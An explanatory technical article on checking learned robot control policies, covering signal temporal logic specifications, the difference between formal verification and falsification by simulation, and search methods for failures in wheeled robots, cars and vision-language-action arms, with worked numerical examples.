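# Formal guarantees and practical scalability in verifying learned robot policies

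## What is checked when a learned robot policy is verified

A learned robot policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to commands for its motors. Engineers train it from demonstrations or by trial and error instead of writing its rules by hand. Verifying a policy means establishing that a robot under its control will behave as required, for example that an arm will not strike the person beside it or that a vehicle will stop in time. Verification draws on control theory and on formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. It also relies on testing, because proofs are often infeasible.

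For example, a wheeled robot has to cross a room to a goal 4 m away. A post stands halfway along the straight path to the goal, so the robot must go around it.

### The closed loop

Four numbers describe the robot at any moment: two for its position, one for its heading and one for its speed. Together they form the state, x. Once a second the policy u takes the state and returns a command for steering and acceleration. Where the robot is a second later depends on the old state, on the command, and on things nobody controls, such as a wheel slipping on the floor. These last make up the disturbance, w. In symbols:

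x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(x(k)), w(k))

Here k counts the seconds and f is a model of how the robot moves. The new state goes back into the policy, so engineers call this a closed loop. A poor command at second 2 puts the robot in a different place at second 3, where the policy may output a command it otherwise wouldn't have.

Besides the equation, the checker has to specify an initial set (here, a square 0.4 m on a side around a starting mark, with narrow ranges for heading and speed), a set of possible disturbances (the wheels slip sideways by at most 0.1 m each second) and a time horizon (6 seconds). Together these determine which runs are at issue, where a run is the sequence of states that follows from one start and one sequence of disturbances. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines its systems using the same elements, and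 adds a set of goal states and a set of states to avoid.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition among tools that verify systems with neural controllers. One benchmark is a simple car with the same four state variables. Its controller has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and issues a new command every 0.2 s. The car starts somewhere in a square 0.05 units wide (5 cm if the unit is the metre), and an error of at most 0.0001 disturbs its acceleration. Within 10 s, and so after at most fifty commands, it must reach a small box around the origin, almost at rest. The tools check whether every one of the infinitely many possible runs from that square does so.

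Verifying a learned robot policy means checking the loop of policy and environment, not the network alone. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) gives the example of a rule that a test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. Nobody can check this rule by inspecting only the vehicle's software, because whether a collision happens also depends on what the pedestrians do.

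### Writing the requirement down

"Avoid the post and get to the goal" is too vague to check because it omits how far the robot must stay from the post and when it must reach the goal. A specification gives these details precisely, and in this field people often write it in signal temporal logic (STL). *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) presents STL as an extension of an older logic for sequences of true-or-false facts. STL adds quantities that vary over time, thresholds on those quantities, and time intervals.

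Let d be the robot's distance from the post and g its distance from the goal, both in metres. Two formulas cover the example:

- □[0,6] (d ≥ 0.5): always, from second 0 to second 6, the robot is at least 0.5 m from the post.
- ◇[0,6] (g ≤ 0.3): eventually, at some moment in those 6 seconds, the robot is within 0.3 m of the goal.

The full specification is that both hold. STL defines whether a run satisfies the specification and also the run's robustness, a number that measures by how much the run satisfies or violates it. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) explains robustness as approximately a signed distance, how far one could perturb the run before it switched between satisfying and violating the specification. Robustness is positive if the run satisfies the specification, negative if the run violates it, and zero at the boundary.

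Suppose the robot swings round the post as follows.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to post, d | 2.00 | 1.36 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| d − 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.40 |
| Distance to goal, g | 4.00 | 3.32 | 2.69 | 2.02 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 − g | −3.70 | −3.02 | −2.39 | −1.72 | −1.04 | −0.37 | 0.16 |

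*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) sets out the rules for combining these margins. The robustness of an "always" is the minimum over time, because the condition must hold at every moment. Here that is 0.21, at second 3. The robustness of an "eventually" is the maximum over time, because the condition needs to hold only once. Here that is 0.16, at second 6. "And" takes the minimum of its two parts, because both must hold, so the robustness of the run is min(0.21, 0.16) = 0.16. The run satisfies the specification, and its tighter margin is at the goal rather than at the post.

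The table gives the robot's distance from the post at only seven moments, so it can miss the closest approach. In this run, the robot drives straight between seconds 2 and 3 and passes the post at 0.70 m, a centimetre closer than any entry in the table. With a fast robot and more time between entries, the difference could be as large as the whole margin.

Units also matter, as Corso and colleagues point out. If someone records the goal distance in centimetres and the post distance in metres, the goal margin becomes 16, and the robustness of the same run rises from 0.16 to 0.21. The verdict stays the same, but the robustness now reflects the post margin instead of the goal margin.

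The specification itself may also be wrong. A robot that shoots through the goal at full speed satisfies "eventually within 0.3 m", though perhaps nobody wanted that. One fix is to nest the operators. The formula ◇[0,6] □[0,2] (g ≤ 0.3) holds only if the robot gets within 0.3 m of the goal by second 6 and then stays there for 2 seconds, so the run must last 8 seconds. No checking method will make this fix on its own, because a proof can be valid even when the formula is wrong.

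### Every run, or one run

So far there is one run with a robustness of 0.16. What the buyer of the robot wants to know is about all of them. Two questions are open:

- Verification: for every start in the initial set and every allowed sequence of disturbances, does the run satisfy the specification?
- Falsification: is there a start in the initial set and an allowed sequence of disturbances for which the run violates it?

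A "no" to either question is a "yes" to the other. Manganaris and colleagues remark that "only a single negation operator" separates the two problems. In practice, however, it matters a great deal which problem one works on.

In a second run from the same start, the wheels slip 0.1 m towards the post in each of the first three seconds, and the policy does not correct for it. At second 3 the robot is 0.41 m from the post, a margin of −0.09. It then recovers and reaches the goal as before, but the "always" condition has already failed, so the robustness of the whole run is −0.09. This start together with this sequence of slips is a counterexample, so the answer to falsification is yes and the answer to verification is no, however many other runs go well.

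Successful runs alone cannot verify a policy, because even ten thousand of them cover only ten thousand of infinitely many cases. To answer the verification question with "yes", a checker needs an argument that covers every case, including those nobody has simulated.

Let ρ* be the lowest robustness of any allowed run. If ρ* is positive, every run satisfies the specification; if it is negative, some run violates it. Simulation can only give an upper bound on ρ*. The first run gives a bound of 0.16, which leaves the sign of ρ* undetermined. The second lowers the bound to −0.09, which establishes a violation. A proof gives a lower bound on ρ* by bounding the behavior of all runs at once, and such bounds are usually somewhat loose.

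### Three verdicts

Suppose the engineers had retrained the policy to correct for slipping, so the second run never occurred. If a proof tool shows that ρ* is at least 0.05, the verdict is "verified". If someone finds a run with negative robustness, the verdict is "falsified". If the tool shows only that ρ* is at least −0.3, and the worst run anyone has found scores 0.16, the verdict is "unknown". The policy may still be safe, because −0.3 is only a lower bound on ρ*.

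A verifier is sound if it never reports a violating system as safe, and complete if it always reaches a correct verdict given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound. It is harder to build a sound verifier that returns "verified" often enough to be useful.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, show how seriously the field takes a wrong verdict. The competition tests tools on networks alone, rather than in a control loop. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so one error cancels fifteen successes. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it, and the organisers check by running the network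 on the input that the tool submitted. This rule is reasonable because a counterexample is much easier to check than a proof.

A violation found in simulation still needs checking. A simulator solves the equations of motion approximately, so a run that just reaches the limit in simulation may not reach it in the exact model. Sasaki and colleagues report that the developers of CORA, one of the competing tools, first simulate random runs. When a run violates the specification, they confirm the violation with a rigorous calculation because "simulations are not sound".

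A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only "given enough time", and that time can be very long. The developers of PyRAT, another tool in the network contest, describe it as complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. But Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying a neural network is an NP-complete problem, which means that the running time of every known algorithm grows very rapidly with the size of the problem in the worst cases. A verifier that is complete for a network alone is also not necessarily complete for a robot that the network steers.

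### What a checker may end up claiming

Reports on robot policies make claims of different strengths. The strongest is "no run in this set fails", which covers every run in the set, however unlikely. A weaker claim is "runs fail with probability at most p". This holds for a stated distribution of starts and disturbances and, when the evidence is a sample of runs, only with a stated level of confidence. A still weaker claim is "we searched and found no failure", which describes the search but does not establish what the robot will do.

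These claims can look alike in a summary, but some can be true of a policy while others are false. Suppose the retrained policy has one flaw left. The robot always clips the 0.5 m limit when it starts from a certain patch of floor, 1 cm square, inside the 0.4 m starting square, and never does when it starts elsewhere in the square. The patch is one part in 1,600 of the starting area. "No run in this set fails" is then false, but "Runs fail with probability at most 0.001" is true if starts are spread evenly over the square. A tester who tries a thousand random starts is slightly more likely than not to miss the patch, and so to report truthfully that the search found no failure. If the owner puts the robot down on the same spot every morning, and that spot lies in the patch, the robot fails every day, because the distribution of starts has changed even though the policy has not.

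Some of the literature does not keep these distinctions clear. Corso and colleagues write that people consider a system safe if they have found no failure "after adequate exploration", or if the estimated probability of failure is low enough. The first criterion depends on what counts as adequate. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) is more cautious, stating that the conclusions of simulation-based testing depend strongly on how representative the sampled conditions are and how well they cover the possibilities. Akinwande and colleagues go further and hold that sampling cannot provide formal guarantees at all, though industry uses it widely because it scales.

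*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, observes that even formal guarantees hold only where the written criteria, state estimates and assumed dynamics match the task. It also distinguishes proofs that cover every trajectory the dynamics can produce from checks that cover a single planned trajectory. Both may be called "formal verification", so a reader has to ask which trajectories were covered.

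### Why learning made the problem harder

Engineers were asking these questions, and proving properties of controllers, long before anybody trained one. But a classical controller for the robot might be a single rule, such as "steer in proportion to the angle between your heading and the goal", and an engineer can work out how that rule affects the robot's motion.

A neural network has no such line, and the checker cannot look up the part responsible for avoiding posts, because training spreads the network's behaviour across its weights and labels none of them. The network can also have too many cases to check one by one. In a layer of 500 ReLU units that takes the four numbers of the robot's state, each unit switches between two modes along a boundary. Together the boundaries can divide the space of states into as many as 2.6 billion regions, each with its own linear rule for the commands.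 That count is for one layer at one step, and the loop applies the layer again at every step. Corso and colleagues conclude that small networks admit formal proofs, while those with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. They would treat the large ones as black boxes, running and observing them without analysing their internals.

Many policies receive camera images instead of the state. The formulas above use distances in metres, but the network's input is a grid of pixels, so a proof about the loop also needs a model of what the camera would record from every position and in all lighting conditions. Testing has a related difficulty, because a simulator can report the exact distance to the post, but on a real robot that distance has to be estimated through perception, as Wan and colleagues note of such checks.

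The best current robot policies also increasingly rely on transformers and diffusion models, which are far larger and less regular than the networks that proof tools handle best. Manganaris and colleagues find that many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, in which signals pass straight from input to output through simple units like the ReLU.

Manganaris and colleagues use "formality" for the strength of a guarantee and "versatility" for the complexity of the specifications, policies and systems that a method can handle. More formal methods tend to be less versatile. So far, most proofs that no run will fail cover modest-sized networks in systems with known dynamics, while simulation works on almost any robot but proves nothing about untested runs.

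## Searching for failures by simulation

A single run with negative robustness shows that a policy violates its specification. Falsification tools search for such a run by simulating the closed loop repeatedly, using earlier results to choose what to simulate next. They need only the policy's commands, so they can test networks far too large for current proof methods.

### The falsification loop

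A tester first decides what may vary from run to run. For the robot that has to get round the post, that is the four numbers of its starting state and the sideways slip in each of the six seconds. A test input is then a list of ten numbers, each with a lower and an upper limit. The simulator turns the list into a run, the STL formula turns the run into a robustness value, and an optimiser picks the next list:

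```
tried = []
repeat until the budget is spent:
    p   = propose(tried)              # start, disturbances, scene
    run = simulate(policy, model, p)
    r   = robustness(run, specification)
    if r < 0: return p and run        # a counterexample
    tried.append((p, r))
return "no counterexample found"
```

Search strategies differ almost entirely in the line that calls `propose`. If the budget runs out first, the verdict stays "unknown".

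Ten numbers are enough here only because the slip stays constant within each second. Real slip varies within a second, and a policy might fail only when the slip changes direction several times a second, which six slip values cannot represent. Choosing how finely to divide time is therefore part of the problem. Corso and colleagues describe a method by Aerts and colleagues (2018) that runs one search inside another. The outer search chooses how finely to divide the disturbance, and the inner search looks for the worst disturbance with that division.

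To test robots with a camera or a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, vary the scene, meaning the surroundings and the start state, and let the simulator produce the sensor readings. They argue that varying the readings directly is a mistake, because most sequences of readings that a search might make up correspond to no possible drive. A car's lidar readings at second 3, for example, depend on where the car is at that moment, which depends on every earlier command.

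The first failure a search finds may be one that almost never happens, such as three full slips in a row towards the post, and an engineer may care more about likelier failures. If the tester has a model of how likely each disturbance is, the search can continue past the first failure and look for the most likely one. Corso and colleagues give a cost function for this. A run's cost is its robustness while it satisfies the specification, and minus the probability density of its disturbances once it fails. If slips follow a bell curve around zero, the most likely violation for the wheeled robot is three slips of just over 0.07 m each.

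### What robustness tells the optimiser

Robustness helps a search only if it changes when the input changes, and often it does not. Take the original policy for the wheeled robot, which does not correct for slipping. Suppose the robot starts exactly on its mark and always recovers in time to reach the goal with the same margin as before, 0.16. Only the slips in the first three seconds then matter. Call their sum S, and count slips towards the post as positive. At second 3 the margin at the post is 0.21 − S, so the robustness of the run is

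min(0.21 − S, 0.16).

Whenever S is below 0.05 m, the goal margin is smaller than the post margin, and the robustness is exactly 0.16. With slips spread evenly between 0.1 m away from the post and 0.1 m towards it, this happens in 68% of runs. An optimiser that starts in this region gets the same value after any slight change to the slips. The post margin alone has no flat region, since it falls by a centimetre for every centimetre of slip towards the post.

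Searching on the parts of a specification separately can therefore help. Corso and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues (2019) that does this. In each round, a bandit algorithm, which shifts its trials towards whichever option has worked best so far, chooses which margin to minimise. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for formulas with badly matched units, but it would also get the search off the flat region here.

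### Choosing the next input

Uniform sampling draws every input independently from the allowed ranges. In the example above, a run fails when the three slips add up to more than 0.21 m. That happens in 1.5% of runs, so a tester should expect to need about 66 runs to find a failure. Uniform sampling assumes nothing about robustness, and because no run depends on an earlier one, all of them can run in parallel on different machines. If a policy fails often, there is little reason to use a more complex method.

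Simulated annealing takes a random walk through the inputs. It changes the current input a little, simulates, and moves to the new input if the robustness is lower. If the robustness is higher by an amount Δ, it still moves with probability exp(−βΔ), where a larger β makes such moves less likely. With β = 14, a step that raises the robustness from 0.16 to 0.21 has a probability of exp(−0.7), or about one half. These uphill moves let the walk leave a local minimum that contains no failure. Testers commonly adjust β until the walk accepts about half of its proposals. The method suits fast simulations and robustness functions with many local minima, but each walk must run its simulations one at a time.

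CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by robustness, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards those with the lowest robustness. On the wheeled robot's post margin, the distribution would shift towards large slips in the first three seconds and stay wide in the last three, where slips don't affect the margin. CMA-ES uses only the ranking, so how steeply robustness falls makes no difference. Each update needs a batch of runs, and a batch whose robustness values are all equal gives no ranking to guide the update.

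When a single run takes minutes, it makes sense to use more computation to choose the next input. Bayesian optimisation does this by fitting a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any new input, the model predicts a robustness μ with uncertainty σ. One common rule is to simulate the input with the lowest μ − ασ, where α sets how much the search favours uncertain inputs. Suppose the model predicts 0.10 for one input with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.20 for another with an uncertainty of 0.15. With α = 2 the scores are 0.06 and −0.10, so the search simulates the second input despite its higher predicted robustness, because its uncertainty is much larger.

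Such a model is a surrogate, which approximates the simulator but takes less computation to run. Corso and colleagues note that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many parameters and many past runs. The remedies they list include fitting separate models to small regions and searching in a random lower-dimensional projection of the inputs. A tester can also replace the Gaussian process with a classifier that predicts only whether a run will fail, which requires no robustness value.

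All these methods fix the whole disturbance before the run starts. Reinforcement learning can instead train an adversary, a second policy that observes the state at each step and then chooses the next disturbance. An adversary for the wheeled robot might learn to push it towards the post whenever the two are level, and could then do so from any start. This gives the tester a rule for producing failures instead of a single failure, but training takes many runs and the simulator has to expose its internal state.

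*RoboMD* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to search for failures in robot arms that handle objects. Instead of pushing the robot, its adversary changes features of the scene, such as the background colour, the shape of an object or the brightness of the room. It searches a continuous space in which a vision-language model has placed images and descriptions with similar meanings close together, so it isn't limited to changes that someone thought to list by hand.

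Vision-language models can also propose where to search. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) looks for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail to handle it. The surface of a digital object can have thousands of points, too many to vary individually, so a vision-language model picks a few and a gradient-free optimiser moves them to deform the object. The experiments cover grasping, precise insertion and opening drawers. On the drawers, points picked by a person caused near-complete failure immediately, so a model's suggestions are most useful where nobody can guess the weak spot.

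### Planning over whole scenes

The methods above simulate every run from the beginning, even if it repeats most of an earlier one. Path-planning methods avoid this by building runs piece by piece. A well-known one, the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), comes from robot motion planning. It keeps a tree of the states reached so far in simulation. In each round, it draws a random state and finds the nearest state in the tree. From there it simulates one step, under a disturbance that leads roughly towards the random state, and adds the result as a new branch. If two runs share their first three seconds, RRT simulates those seconds only once.

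This works for wheel slip, which acts step by step, but not for an obstacle that is on the track from the start. Another limit, which Elimelech and colleagues point out, is that a half-finished run can show that an "always" condition has failed but not that an "eventually" condition will fail.

Their own method, which they call meta-planning, grows a tree of scenes. Each node holds an environment, the complete run that the tested system produced in it, and the sensor readings along the way. A branch leads to a slightly changed environment and its new run. The planner steers a "meta-system", which contains the vehicle, its controller and its surroundings, towards any scene in which the vehicle fails, whereas an ordinary motion planner steers a vehicle through space.

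The test case is a simulated car whose neural controller reads 100 × 50 pixel lidar images. The car must reach the end of a winding track without leaving it or hitting any of three round obstacles, and the search must find obstacle positions that make the car crash.

1. Pick a scene from the tree. In 80% of rounds, take the one in which the car came closest to a collision. In the rest, draw a random layout of obstacles and take the scene most similar to it.
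2. Shift a random selection of the obstacles by random amounts.
3. Find the first moment at which the lidar would have returned a different image. Until then the car would have driven exactly as before, so simulate only what comes after.
4. Stop if the car crashes. Otherwise add the new scene to the tree.

The full RRT version also simulates the random layouts and compares the car's paths as well as the obstacles. A greedy version always takes the scene closest to a collision, and a random version picks scenes at random. Elimelech and colleagues tested these versions and one other against uniform sampling, Bayesian optimisation and a genetic algorithm, which makes new layouts by combining and altering the best old ones. Each of the eight methods made 20 attempts on each of three track lengths. The table gives the average number of scenes tested before the first crash, followed by the average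 number of control steps simulated.

| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 84 / 3,009 | 182 / 11,564 | 240 / 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 / 3,457 | 193 / 12,586 | 211 / 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 / 2,199 | 123 / 7,901 | 156 / 14,411 |
| Random tree | 112 / 3,354 | 133 / 6,537 | 197 / 12,673 |
| Greedy tree | 78 / 2,509 | 115 / 5,503 | 143 / 10,372 |
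| Tree as in steps 1–4 | 57 / 1,766 | 96 / 4,703 | 110 / 7,518 |
| Full RRT | 72 / 2,397 | 88 / 4,524 | 120 / 8,250 |

On the long track, the four-step method needed about half as much simulation as Bayesian optimisation. It tested 110 scenes rather than 156, and simulated about 68 control steps per scene rather than 92 because it reused the part of the run that had not changed.

Elimelech and colleagues explain that a tree does well here because it keeps older scenes that the search can go back to. The car crashes only when the obstacles stand in particular positions relative to one another. Shifting one obstacle slightly can make the car pass on the other side of that obstacle, and the distance to a collision then jumps. A search that follows the latest result therefore easily ends in a dead end.

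Under uniform sampling, the number of tests before the first failure has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, so an average over 20 attempts has a standard error of more than a fifth of the mean. The gap between 84 and 57 on the short track could easily be due to chance, though the gap between 240 and 110 on the long track is less likely to be. Bayesian optimisation also ran with the default settings of a public package, and it had to treat the obstacles as numbered, although swapping two identical obstacles changes nothing. A specialist might have got better results from it.

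These failures were not rare either. Even on the long track, about one in 240 random layouts made the car crash. Elimelech and colleagues claim only that meta-planning deserves a place among the available methods and that different methods may work best on different systems. The table supports these claims. It also shows that a clever search can waste effort on an easy problem, since the genetic algorithm and the random tree both did worse than uniform sampling on the short track.

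### Why the size of the policy hardly matters

Even one layer of 500 ReLU units can create billions of linear regions, and a proof may have to handle many of them. A simulated run needs only the linear rule for the robot's current state. The simulator computes the two commands by multiplying the four state variables by the weights of the 500 units and combining the results. This takes about 3,000 multiplications and doesn't require locating the regions.

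Simulation testing works with any network that a computer can run. A larger network takes longer to compute each command, roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, but the tester does not have to analyse it. The procedure is the same whatever the activation functions, architecture or training method. The policy could even run on someone else's server, with the tester sending observations and receiving commands.

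The total computing time is the number of runs times the time per run. The size of the policy affects only the time per run, and for a camera-based robot the simulator may need much of that time anyway to compute the physics and render the images. The number of runs depends on how many parameters the search has, how rare failures are, and how well robustness can be used to locate them.

Adding parameters can make failures much harder to find by uniform sampling, even when the policy, the robot and the worst case stay the same. Suppose the slip changes every tenth of a second instead of every second, by at most 0.01 m each time. The worst total push over three seconds is still 0.3 m, and the robot still fails when the sum exceeds 0.21 m, but there are now 30 slips to choose instead of three. Independent random slips add up to 0.21 m only if almost all of them point the same way. The chance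 of this is less than one in a trillion, compared with 1.5% for three slips. Uniform sampling is therefore impractical, but a search that follows the post margin still gets closer to failure with every slip it turns towards the post.

Rare failures pose a separate difficulty. The retrained policy failed only from a patch covering one part in 1,600 of the starting square, so uniform sampling would need 1,600 runs on average to hit it, which at a minute a run would take more than a day on one machine. A guided search will find the patch much sooner if robustness falls gradually towards it, but no search that relies on robustness can be expected to beat chance if the robot behaves well right up to the patch's edge. Estimating how often such failures occur requires other sampling methods.

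### Systems that see through a camera

Camera images make the space of test inputs very large. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) considers a car that brakes automatically when a neural network recognises an obstacle in a camera image. The specification is that the car always stays more than 5 m from the obstacle. There are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 × 600 pixels, a number with over four million digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera would record, and most of the rest are irrelevant to whether the car stops in time.

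Dreossi and colleagues split the search into two parts. They first replace the network with two imaginary classifiers, one always right and one always wrong, and run an ordinary STL falsifier on the rest of the car with each. This search involves only a few quantities, such as speed and distance. The car may be safe with both classifiers if it is far away and slow, and it may violate the rule with both if it is already too close and too fast. An error by the network can matter only in the remaining conditions, where the car is safe with the classifier that is always right and unsafe with the one that is always wrong.

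A second tool then searches only that region for errors made by the real network. It describes images by a small set of parameters, samples those parameters systematically, and checks which of the resulting images the network gets wrong. It runs only the classifier, so each test takes little compute. The errors it finds go back to the falsifier, which simulates the whole car to check whether they lead to a violation. Many will not, because the network may misclassify one image but classify the next correctly in time for the car to stop. If none of the errors leads to a violation, the tools revise the region and try again.

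The split assumes that an occasional mistake does no more harm than a constant one, which may not be true of every controller. If the assumption is wrong, the search can miss failures, but it cannot produce false ones because the last step always simulates the complete system. Dreossi and colleagues demonstrated the method on emergency braking with the image classifiers AlexNet and Inception-v3, and later on a braking system in Udacity's simulator. They described it as the first method to falsify temporal-logic specifications of a closed loop with learned components.

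The method requires perception to be clearly separate from control. Many newer robot policies use a single network that maps images directly to motor commands, so they have no perception component to replace with a perfect classifier.

### Failure searches on vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the apple", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. These models have billions of parameters. Researchers usually judge them by their success rate on a fixed or random set of scenes. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) instead searched for cases where the models fail.

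The study tested OpenVLA (7 billion parameters), π0, GR00T-N1.6 and EO-1. The task was to grasp one of seven objects, among them a can, a carrot and a sponge, and lift it off a simulated table. The study used this task because it is simple and the models had done best on it in earlier studies. A test input consists of the object, its position and its orientation, so the search space is very small.

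Their search begins by spreading tests out, always choosing the candidate scene farthest from those already tried. As soon as it has seen at least one success and one failure, it trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict failure from the scene. Each new candidate then gets the score

α · (predicted probability of failure) + (1 − α) · (distance from earlier scenes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1).

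The search runs the candidate with the highest score and retrains the forest on the result. The weight α grows with the number of tests, from 0.1 at test 20 of 200 to a maximum of 0.85 at test 170, so the search gradually shifts from exploration to exploitation. A simpler variant sorts the candidates by distance and runs the first one that the classifier predicts will fail. Neither method uses a robustness value. The simulator reports only success or failure, and the classifier trained on those results guides the search.

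Kanwal and colleagues gave each of six methods 200 tests per model on four models and repeated each search ten times, for a total of 48,000 simulated tests. The table shows the share of tests that ended in failure.

| Policy | Random scenes | Spread-out scenes | Best guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
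| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

For GR00T-N1.6, that means about 131 failures in 200 tests, compared with 71 for random scenes. Spreading the tests out made almost no difference on its own, so the gain comes from the classifier. The failures must cluster in parts of the scene space, since a classifier can learn where they are from a few dozen results.

Kanwal and colleagues write that the success rate of GR00T-N1.6 "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%". The rate dropped because the search selected scenes in which failure was predicted, not because the policy got worse. The failure rate in those scenes is therefore not an estimate of how often the robot will fail in use. A better search would have produced a lower success rate from the same policy.

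The extra failures also added little variety. Kanwal and colleagues divided the arm's possible movements into bins and counted the bins that contained at least one failure. For GR00T-N1.6, the share rose from 78.2% with random scenes to 83.0% with guided search, while the number of failures nearly doubled. Random scenes had already exposed failures on nearly all of the seven objects. When a policy drops or misses the object in a third of scenes, random testing is enough to show that it is unreliable. Guided search also shows where failures are densest, which is useful to whoever trains the next version. It will have more to contribute if policies improve until they rarely fail in random scenes, though these experiments do not test that case.

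The tests do show that the method can handle large policies. OpenVLA got the same 200 tests as the other three models, and none of the four required access to its internals. Kanwal and colleagues list the limits of their study: one task, seven objects, simulation only, and policies that behave partly at random. Because of this randomness, a policy that fails in a scene once may succeed on a second attempt, so a tester should repeat a failure before relying on it. A failure in a simulator also still has to be reproduced on the real arm.

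Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLAMotor*, use the policy's internal state to choose tests. They generate random scenes and record this state just before the network outputs a movement. They then keep the scenes whose states lie farthest from anything in the training data, and drop near-duplicates. Across four manipulation tasks in simulation, 92% of the selected tests ended in failure. How much the selection helped depends on how often unselected scenes fail, and OpenVLA failed in 95% of the random scenes that Kanwal and colleagues tried. The method is also less general than falsification usually is, because it requires access to the network's internals and training data.

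Liao and colleagues then use the failures to create training data. An agent built on a vision-language model examines each failed run and assembles a corrected one from a library of basic skills. If the corrected run succeeds in simulation, it becomes a training example. They report that retraining on these examples improved the success rate by 49% in simulation and by 58% on real robot arms.

All of these searches need a test that distinguishes success from failure, and there may be no good formula for one when the instruction is open-ended. For example, "grasped and lifted" counts a run as a success even if the arm knocks over everything else on the table. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) instead compares runs with each other, using five VLA models and four tasks. For instance, if a tester rewords an instruction without changing its meaning, the arm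 should move much as it did before. If it doesn't, the tester has found a fault without having to define a correct movement.

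## Why finding no failure is not a guarantee

If a tester simulates the retrained wheeled robot a thousand times, using the best search available, and every run satisfies the specification, the verdict is still "unknown". Any method that only runs the policy and looks at the results has this limit, however good its search is.

### A second policy with the same test results

In a thousand runs of six commands each, the tester has seen the policy's commands in 6,000 states. Let z be one of the numbers in the state, the robot's position along the line from the starting mark to the goal. The tests cover at most 6,000 values of z, with gaps between them. Take two neighbouring values, both positions that the robot reached at second 5, about 3.33 m along. Between them lies an untested gap from a to a + 2h, where h may be a small fraction of a millimetre. Three ReLU units are enough to build a bump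 that fits in the gap:

b(z) = (c/h) · [ReLU(z − a) − 2 ReLU(z − a − h) + ReLU(z − a − 2h)]

All three units output 0 below a. The first raises b from 0 to c between a and a + h. The second then brings b back to 0 at a + 2h, and the third keeps it at 0 after that.

A second policy adds this bump, which makes the robot brake, to the old policy. It gives the same commands as the old policy in all 6,000 tested states. The thousand runs are therefore unchanged, because each run starts where it did before and the same command in the same state leads to the same next state.

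The second policy still fails. If the start and the slips change gradually from those of one neighbouring test to those of the other, the robot's position at second 5 moves across the gap. For some start in between, the robot is therefore at the top of the bump at second 5, moving at about 0.67 m/s with 0.67 m to go. If c is large enough to bring the robot steadily to a halt over the last second, it covers half that distance and stops about 0.34 m from the goal, but the specification requires it to stop within 0.3 m.

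Suppose two policies produce the same test results, but the second is unsafe. A method that uses only those results must return the same verdict for both, so if it returns "verified" for the first, it is not sound. To be sound, it could return "verified" only if the robot would be safe whatever its policy did.

Choosing the tests adaptively doesn't help. The search picks its first test before it has seen any result, so both policies get the same first test and produce the same result. It picks the second test based on that result, so the second test is also the same, and this continues until the budget runs out. The argument holds whether a Gaussian process, a trained adversary or a language model picks the tests.

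This argument does not hold for a method that analyses the network's weights, because the second policy has three more units than the first. Tools that prove properties of a policy therefore need access to the network.

### How often random tests miss

A tester who draws new random inputs may hit the bump, since nobody can place it in advance where the samples won't fall. What random testing offers is a probability. If failures take up a share p of the input space, one uniform sample misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all miss with probability

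(1 − p)^n.

If a policy has a probability p = 0.0001 of failing on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures is 86% after 1,500 runs and 22% after 15,000. A tester who stops at 1,500 runs will usually report, accurately, that no failures occurred, even though the policy can fail.

When a robot has many inputs, a failure region with a share of only 0.0001 can still be wide in every direction. Suppose the wheeled robot, which has ten inputs, fails whenever each input lies in a particular 40% of its range. The failure region's share of the whole space is then 0.4^10, or about 0.0001.

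Guided search has no such formula. The probability of a miss depends on how robustness varies around the failure, which the tester doesn't know.

### An assumption that turns samples into a proof

Training would probably hardly ever produce a bump a fraction of a millimetre wide, but this is an assumption about the policy that the tests have not confirmed. If the assumption is stated precisely, a finite number of samples can be enough for a proof.

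It is usually stated with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply a function can change. Suppose each coordinate of a test input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate. If robustness has Lipschitz constant 1, moving an input by some distance changes the robustness by at most that distance.

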